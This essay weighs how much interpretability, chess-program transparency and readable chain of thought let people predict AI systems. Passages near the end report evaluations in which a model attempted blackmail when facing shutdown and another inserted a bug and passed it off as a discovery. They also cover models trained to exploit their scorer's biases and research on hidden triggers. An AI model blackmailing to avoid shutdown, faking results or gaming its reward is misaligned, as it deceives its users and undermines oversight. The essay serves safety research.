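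The researchers then wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a model is right at least a certain share of the time. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model mixes contributions from the numbers it reads, in proportion to their weights. If the model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The shortest proofs also use the details of how the model weights and copies numbers.

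| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified account of the weighting | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of how much the explanation leaves out, which is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour in full. Proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter, but their guarantees were weaker. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by only another factor of sixteen, and its guarantee is a further 25 points lower.

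The guarantees weaken because the explanations aren't quite true of the models. One family of short proofs treats the weighting as depending only on the size of each number, which is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, models that fitted this description more closely tended to have stronger guarantees. The trend was clear but loose, and Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

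Small errors also add up. The weighting comes from multiplying four tables of numbers. When the researchers simplified each table separately, they had to assume in the proof that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the assumed error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. That would be a serious problem for proofs about large models, which have many more places for errors to arise.

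*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, whatever method produced them. A good explanation should yield a strong guarantee from a short computation.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Unlike a proof, an estimate can rely on what is likely instead of allowing for the worst case. ARC works on such estimates as an alternative to sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. Someone who has studied the system and knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the three chances to get one in 10¹⁸ for an alarm. Estimating the three chances separately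 takes about three million samples. Someone who didn't know about the conditions would need around 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the chance of an alarm.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did this for real networks, though only ones with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, spreads and correlations, and computes how each layer changes it. This gives an estimate of the network's average output without running it on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In a test on rare events, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, which would usually include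 no such event.

The advantage shrinks in deeper networks, and at eight layers the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized its code. Most importantly, training creates structure that the method isn't designed to account for. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result part of a "base case" and predicts that trained networks will be much harder. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that, given a record of how a network got its weights, reasoning about its structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, but would not learn the moves of any game.

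The explanations ARC has in mind needn't make sense to people. They could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, provided an algorithm can use them. Such an explanation would make a system easier to predict without helping people understand it.

### Measuring understanding by the work it saves

We can therefore measure how well someone understands a system by how much computation their understanding saves in answering a given question to a given accuracy. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, treats the comparison with sampling as a possible formal definition of this kind of interpretability. The measure has to specify the question because an explanation that saves nearly all the work of finding out how often a network is right may save none of the work of predicting what it will do with one difficult input.

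Understanding a good planner may shorten the calculation least for its hard choices. Suppose that in some positions a quick rule picks the same move as a long search. A planner that uses its time well would apply the rule there and search only in the other positions. To predict its moves in those other positions with less computation, an observer would need a shortcut that the planner had not found. Vinge's Principle already rules out a complete set of shortcuts that a weaker player could use unaided, but this argument also applies to observers with computers.

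Nothing above proves this conjecture. It also assumes that a planner wastes no computation, which training does not guarantee. The clock-face network used more than 200,000 weights and a good deal of trigonometry for sums a schoolchild can do. Someone with months to study a planner may likewise find shortcuts it doesn't use.

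## What chess programs show

Chess is the best test of how much seeing inside a program helps us predict it, because people have built superhuman chess programs from both readable and unreadable parts. The rules and the aim are the same for every program, so we can compare one that people wrote line by line with one that trained itself. Players have also studied these programs for almost thirty years, long enough to have found some of the shortcuts to prediction that understanding a planner might offer.

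### Deep Blue

Deep Blue chose its moves by search and evaluation:

1. It generated the legal moves in the current position, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. The 1996 version examined every line for 12 half-moves (six by each side) and followed some lines further.
2. At the end of each line it scored the position by adding up points for features such as the pieces each side had left and the safety of the kings.
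3. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would always choose the move that was best for itself.
4. It played the first move of the line that came out best.

Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White. Black will choose the second, so A is worth −1. After B, the replies lead to +0.5 and +0.2, so B is worth +0.2 and the program plays it. A method called alpha-beta search avoids much of this work. If the program has already worked out B, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, because the other reply can't raise A's value.

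The designers' slides on Deep Blue for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe 480 chess chips and an aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books. The machine therefore scored positions on features that chess players already had names for. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, claims that the engineers could have stated exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated as it ran, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. This claim comes from the website rather than the engineers, but it fits the design.

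Deep Blue's engineers could say what any one score meant, but the reason for a move lay in billions of scores that nobody had stored. Horgan interviewed them for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* three weeks after Kasparov won the 1996 match. When an IBM publicist suggested that they explain some of the machine's moves, Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, replied that this was hard because the machine had searched something like 20 billion moves. Chung-Jen Tan, the manager, added that even recording that many positions was hard, so the machine printed only its preferred line.

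The builders couldn't have foreseen the moves either, since they played worse than their machine. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, told Horgan that any cheap commercial program could beat him easily.

Even running a second Deep Blue would not always have predicted the first one's moves. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed its predecessor, said that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because many processors shared the search. Small differences in timing can change which lines such a search explores first. Knowing what the numbers mean doesn't remove this variation, which is an exception to the rule that a digital machine repeats itself.

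Access to the program did help when something went wrong. Campbell recalled on UALR Public Radio (2014) that near the end of the first game in 1997, which Deep Blue was losing, the machine was calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports a designer's explanation that a glitch had stopped the machine from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played a random one. Kasparov took the move for deep strategy. Some people think this unsettled him for the rest of the match, although Campbell told CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue* that he wasn't sure it had. Kasparov could see only the move, but the engineers could look for the cause in the program, and they fixed the bug before the second game.

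### Stockfish's change of evaluation

Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, combines the same kind of search with its own evaluation. For years that evaluation was a formula. Experts wrote its terms by hand to represent chess concepts, and the project tuned them by playing test games. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the same job, trained on millions of positions that had been scored by moderately deep searches.

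Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the hand-written formula. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, or a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. In a second test of 40,000 games, with more time and more processors, the lead was 89 points. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a Lichess page that quotes the project's wiki. At that gap, the formula would score roughly 19 per cent against the network. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023.

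The program's evaluation became much more opaque in that period. With the formula, a person could split a position's score of +1.2 into its terms and see how much came from, say, the safety of the king. No one has divided up the network's score in this way. But the network can't be what made Stockfish's moves impossible for people to predict, because the hand-written version already played better than any person. Restoring the old evaluation would bring back the terms and weaken the program, but people still couldn't predict its moves.

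Stockfish became stronger and more opaque at the same time, so comparing its versions doesn't isolate the effect of opacity. The Stockfish team credits better network training for part of the strength of version 14, which was at least 400 Elo points ahead of version 7, a top program in 2016. The team's tests count wins and losses, so they don't show whether the network made individual moves harder to guess. Testing that would require asking strong players to predict both versions' moves in the same positions.

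SamCopeland notes in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined more than 50 million positions a second with the network, half as many as before. It still played better because it evaluated each position more accurately. A full record of its search would be shorter than the old version's, but each score would be harder to explain.

### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a given small set of pieces. A computer builds it backwards from checkmate:

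1. It lists every arrangement of the pieces and marks those in which the player to move is checkmated.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no new position qualifies. The positions that remain are draws.

The table also records how many moves each win takes. Six pieces can be arranged on the board in fewer than 70 billion ways, so a computer can work through them all, although early tables of this size took unusual effort to build.

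In the 1990s the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a chess position in which a king, rook and knight can beat a king and two knights, but need 243 moves to force mate or a capture that leads to a simpler win. In an ordinary tournament, the defender could claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through such a win and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

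Nothing is hidden about a program that plays by looking up positions in a table. Each entry has a plain meaning, such as "White wins in 200 moves", and anyone can look it up before the move. A beginner can use the table to predict perfect play, apart from choices between equally good moves, but even a grandmaster who has seen how the table works can't do so without consulting it. According to the table, a particular move wins because every defence fails, and the proof of this is a very large number of further entries.

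Some endings have a shortcut. A player with king and rook can drive a bare king to the edge of the board using a method that beginners learn in an afternoon, which replaces thousands of tablebase entries. Nobody has found a method as short for rook and knight against two knights. Full transparency lets people look for one, but there may not be one simple enough to remember.

### Looking inside AlphaZero and Leela

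DeepMind's AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then uses those suggestions to decide which lines to explore. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the network's activations to read off something about the position, such as whether a king is safe. If the formula also works on new positions, the activations contain that information. The paper found many strong correspondences between the activations and human concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

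Probing is a limited guide to what a chess program will do. A network may hold information without using it to choose a move. Researchers can also probe only for concepts they have already thought of, so they could find many familiar concepts in a network and still miss the reason for a move that depends on an idea unknown to people.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether a network can plan without a separate search. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. The programmers wrote no look-ahead into that step, but the researchers found that the network had learned some. When they altered the activations for squares that mattered only later in the best line, the network's choice of first move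 often changed. They also trained a probe that identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network favoured a single line.

Jenner and colleagues could not say exactly how the network does this. They chose unusually complex positions, and they tested one line of play at a time, so they didn't show that the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the work to longer plans and alternative moves, using a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences the network learned in training can override its look-ahead. If so, someone who found the look-ahead and read its result correctly could still predict the wrong move.

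Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced parts of Leela's network with sparse substitutes, in which only a few units are active at a time and each is easier to interpret. In a detailed case study, they traced paths through these units that corresponded to recognisable tactical considerations and could be checked by experiment. They still describe the internal computation of such networks as largely opaque. These studies have removed some of the opacity, but none of them lets people work out Leela's moves without running it.

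### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and then to teach them. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to help another player solve a task. They searched for concepts in five steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These were positions in which late training had changed the program's choice.
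2. They took the line that AlphaZero's search chose and several worse lines that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each.
3. They looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, that separated the two kinds of line. If *z* is the list of activations at one step, the score *v · z* comes from multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The score had to be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to prevent something. Each such *v* was a candidate concept.
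4. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
5. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each *v* from patterns of activations in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from as many positions in human games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

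Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed. Many of the others were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the low pass rate doesn't show that the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. The novelty test is also indirect, because it compares AlphaZero's games with human games, and a grandmaster may know ideas that rarely appear in either.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured both how much they had learned and how well they could predict the program. The paper reports the scores without naming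 the players. The last column below converts its percentages into numbers of puzzles, using the total each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

In total, the four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the teaching and 24 of 52 (46 per cent) after it. These were hard positions chosen for the study, so the figures don't measure how often a grandmaster can predict AlphaZero's moves in an ordinary game.

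In a position from one of the successful lessons, the grandmaster had moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move weakened the king's defences. As a result, in one critical line White could sacrifice the queen and gain an advantage, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculation. This player had found none of AlphaZero's four plans for the concept before the lesson, and found two of four afterwards.

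Another concept involved playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards, because of a reply that AlphaZero's calculation had shown to be harmless. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but judged it differently and chose another.

All four players improved, but the sample is tiny, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised on unrelated positions, although the researchers ran that comparison for the student networks. Kramnik had also worked with McGrath and colleagues on AlphaZero, so at least one player knew the program well before the test. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in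 AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says that the results "suggest" an improvement, which suits the evidence better than the earlier paper's "show".

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to choose the puzzles, but the players learned from moves and calculations on a board. A good teacher without access to the network might have achieved part of the gain by picking instructive games. Still, this is direct evidence that looking inside a stronger player can help people catch up with it. The researchers think the players might have learned more with unlimited time instead of a fixed amount. They also accept that people can't acquire AlphaZero's capacity for calculation, which limits how far such lessons can close the gap.

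### Differences between chess and other tasks

The rules of chess are fixed and short. Deep Blue could list every legal move because there are usually only a few dozen, and a tablebase can cover every arrangement of a few pieces because the number of arrangements is limited. An AI agent with a computer can write a new program or send a message to a stranger, and nobody can list everything it might write. Both chess players can also see everything that matters to the position, whereas an agent's plan may depend on a price or a person its observer doesn't know about.

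People also know a chess program's goal. When AlphaZero gives up material, a grandmaster can assume the sacrifice is meant to help it win, and can test the idea by playing on. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. If an agent does something odd in a laboratory or a company, its user may not know whether it has found a better way to reach the user's goal or is pursuing a different one.

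All of this makes a stronger player unusually easy to predict and learn from in chess. Grandmasters still miss most of AlphaZero's moves in hard positions after a lesson, and they would probably find a comparable planner even harder to predict in a less orderly setting. But Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and they warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. Many everyday tasks need less calculation than chess, and a person who can read a system's reasons may be able to predict much more of what it does on those tasks, even if the system is better at them.

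## What interpretability can remove

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that people can't "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour in AI models because they don't understand the models' internal mechanisms. His examples include deception and power-seeking, which training might produce even though nobody programs them in. He also thinks testing a model from the outside is an unreliable way to find out whether it is deceptive, and compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

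His claim covers two kinds of ignorance. A model's weights may already give it a tendency to lie in certain situations without anyone having noticed, or the model may work out a harmful way of doing a task that its developers would never have thought of. Someone who understood the weights could find the tendency, but they couldn't read off the plan in the same way, because it doesn't exist until the model has reasoned about the task. So opacity explains why people miss tendencies, but only part of why they fail to foresee plans.

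### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an ideal observer could learn about an agent without looking inside it. Their agent has an internal model of how the world works and always makes the decision that is best according to that model. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has complete statistics on what follows each decision in the training environment. The agent's beliefs about those consequences are correct. The observer then has to predict what the agent will do after something in the environment changes.

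Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer has to show that the agent would rate it below some alternative under every internal model that fits the records.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. In the training records, 40 per cent of patients already had that blood pressure. B worked for all of them and A worked for half. For the other 60 per cent, the records don't show how either treatment would work once the drug had changed their blood pressure. B might therefore help anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and A anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. These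 ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. The AI might expect B to help 80 per cent of patients and A only 20 per cent, or it might expect B to help 40 per cent and A 80 per cent. Both sets of beliefs fit the training records, but they lead to opposite choices.

The paper's main bound generalises this calculation. For every case the records don't cover, the observer assumes the best about the decision they want to rule out and the worst about an alternative. They can rule the decision out only if the alternative still does better. In the example, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the training patients had already had the new blood pressure, assuming the same success rates among them.

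The records can't rule out any decision if the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but nobody can say how. The same is true if the agent is maximising something other than what the observer thinks it is, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

An observer who could look inside the medical AI and see which internal model it had would just need to compare two numbers to predict its choice. The only obstacle is that the internal model is hidden. In chess, everyone already knows the rules that a program uses to work out the consequences of its moves, and the difficulty is in doing the calculation. So good enough interpretability would remove the limit that Bellot and colleagues found, but not the one in Vinge's Principle.

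### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest way to look inside a model is with a probe, which researchers have used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. To detect harmful intent, for example, someone could fit a probe to a language model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

Sparse features let researchers search a model without first choosing which concepts to look for. Amodei explains that most units in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more concepts than it has units. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list. They then label each feature, often with an AI's help, by looking at the texts in which it is strong. One of Amodei's examples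 represents "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the list is at most about 3 per cent complete.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then drop the weak links. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". By 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of such chains of features, called circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

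A graph or a probe suggests what caused an answer. Researchers test this by changing an activation and running the model again. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described one such test, called activation patching, in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Suppose we ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part of the network carries the relevant knowledge. Neuroscientists can't run the same experiment because they can't return a brain to exactly the same state and change one thing.

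Successful interventions can still mislead people. Nanda gave the example of researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work found that if someone told such a model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it also answered Rome. According to Nanda, the edit had added a very strong new signal that drowned out the old fact without removing it.

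### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9

In 2024 people noticed that language models often said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Anyone who understands decimals can answer that question, so the models hadn't surprised people by reasoning better than they did. The surprise came from opacity. Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated the mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model:

1. They collected the texts that most strongly activated each neuron (a single unit of the network).
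2. They trained another model to describe in English what those texts had in common. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, report that on automated measures the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.
3. They asked Llama which number was bigger, and it chose 9.11.
4. They looked up the neurons that had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest had descriptions about the 9/11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses.
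5. They suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, and Llama gave the right answer.

9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse number. Yudkowsky, who tells the story with Nate Soares on If Anyone Builds It, writes that he had never before seen anyone directly find and remove a cause of a language model's mistake. He adds that fixing the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

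The explanation came after the mistake, but people could use it to make predictions. If it's right, Llama should do worse on numbers that look like verses, such as 3.9 and 3.16, than on numbers that don't, such as 71.9 and 71.46. Testing many such pairs would show how much of the problem the explanation accounts for. Correcting one answer can't show that, since suppressing other neurons might also have corrected it.

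### Plans and unspoken words in Claude

By 2025, Amodei could report that Anthropic's circuit research showed a model planning its rhymes ahead when it wrote poetry. The model picked a word for the end of a line before writing the words that led up to it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the same thing in a newer Claude model with a different method, which they call the Jacobian lens. It works as follows:

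1. They take a thousand ordinary prompts and calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, at that point in the text and at every later point.
2. They average these effects into a single table of numbers, J. In symbols, J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the activations at the chosen layer and h_final those at the last layer.
3. To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word.
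4. The words with the highest scores are the ones that those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night,". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, it wrote "morning light" instead. The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the planned rhyme was influencing the words leading up to it.

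An observer with the lens could predict the end of the line several words early because the model had already chosen it. The plan did not exist before the model read the first line.

The lens also shows intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, and the lens showed "spider". Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the intermediate step was swapped for another from the same category. The model gave the answer that fit the replacement 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the models tested, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

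Other computations don't depend on what the lens shows. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Someone who saw "French" in the lens would have predicted the author correctly but the language of the continuation incorrectly.

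The representations that the lens picks out account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any one layer. The lens covers only concepts that the model can write as a single word or word fragment, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might entirely miss a kind of misbehaviour that the model has practised enough. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the figures here come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

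An accurate reading of a model's activations can still suggest the wrong prediction about what it will do. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". An observer might well have predicted blackmail, but the model didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those and related words from the activations, the model said it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Although the lens was a poor guide to what the model would do in the test, it gave the researchers a reason to doubt that the model would behave as well outside it.

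### Facts, triggers, lies and aims

People hope to use interpretability to find out which facts a model holds, whether it has a hidden trigger, whether it is lying and what its goals are. Researchers have made the most progress on individual facts. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in a model's activations, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It is harder to show that a model lacks a fact. Nanda told Wiblin that methods meant to remove knowledge from a model usually only suppress it, and that someone with full control of the model can often undo the suppression quite easily.

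A hidden trigger is an input that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Testers can't try every input, and activations recorded on ordinary inputs may look normal because the trigger is missing. The trigger must leave some trace in the weights, but according to *If Anyone Builds It*, researchers usually study activations, because it is easier to find out what a model is thinking than why. Researchers have had some success finding flaws that they planted themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools. But finding a planted flaw is much easier than showing that a large model has no hidden trigger.

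The lens has revealed a model preparing to deceive someone. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and then "fake" before any word connected with deception appeared in its text. But the lens also showed "fake" when Opus 4.5 recognised that some search results were invented, and when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the blackmail scenario was a test. We therefore can't tell from "fake" alone whether the model is deceiving someone or thinks someone is deceiving it. We also can't estimate from a handful of selected cases how often a lie detector based on the lens would raise a false alarm.

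The evidence about aims comes mostly from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. These words were easier to interpret than they would be in a model with an unknown aim, because the researchers knew what they had trained each model to do.

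*Alignment and Control* (MINT Research, August 2026) suggests another difficulty. It describes an experiment with "readers", language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Some of the models they examined had a planted interest in Italian food, and others had one in submarines. A reader built on a model with neither interest detected the Italian-food models with an accuracy of about 0.65, and one built on a submarine model detected them with an accuracy of about 0.57. Each reader with a planted interest detected the other interest but missed its own. Developers who build a reader from the model they want to check may therefore miss what the two have in common.

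### How far interpretability can go

Nanda once had much higher hopes for interpretability. In the interview with Wiblin, he said the most ambitious version, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. He doesn't expect it before companies deploy human-level systems. He still thinks that detecting deception with medium reliability would be very useful alongside other safeguards. Wiblin replied that if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, the deception could be in the other 10 per cent.

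Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what people want to predict. If errors are scattered roughly at random, a tool that catches most of them removes most of the problem. But if training rewards a model for avoiding whatever the tool detects, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be the kind the tool can't detect.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists don't try to explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The proofs about small networks discussed earlier support this point, since shorter proofs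 tended to give weaker guarantees.

They also think the field has a poor record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were making work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

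This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model in terms a person can remember. It is weaker against interpretability in general, because predicting one kind of behaviour doesn't require explaining everything else. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend looking for patterns across many neurons and using them to monitor and change what a model does, which also requires examining its internal numbers. The Jacobian lens, which came out a year after their article, lets researchers read such patterns without first explaining each neuron.

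Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research and have urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but on If Anyone Builds It they guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. Their standard is Deep Blue, whose engineers knew what every number in it meant. Their guess predates the 2026 work, but nothing in that work comes near this standard. They also worry that models are becoming more complex faster than researchers can learn to read them.

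Amodei shares the worry about speed, but answers that each advance helps people diagnose more problems, even if they never understand everything. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The results since then make progress on this narrower goal more credible, but they still come largely from selected cases and planted flaws, and meeting the goal would still leave some problems undetected.

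Interpretability also competes with the much easier method of reading what a model writes while it reasons. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues call this one of the best safety techniques available, and say it works so well that researchers struggle to tell whether their more elaborate methods are improving. They have published nine tasks on which reading alone falls short, some of which involve predicting what a model will do next.

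## What a readable chain of thought can remove

Most people can't multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but they can do it on paper. They write down 347 × 200 = 69,400, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then add the results to get 99,242. Anyone watching can follow the method and catch a wrong line before the answer appears. Reasoning models write chains of thought for much the same reason that people use paper, so an observer can learn something from the text about how a model reaches its answer.

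### Why hard problems force a model to write

A transformer passes information up through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. Results from a high layer can reach a lower one only when the model writes a word, which it then reads in at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text.

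Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of a problem takes at least one layer. The model can do at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write something. A problem with 500 such steps needs at least nine passes through its layers, so the model must write at least eight intermediate words before its answer. It will usually need many more, because a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can distinguish only 50,000 possible results, too few to cover every whole number up to 99,242.

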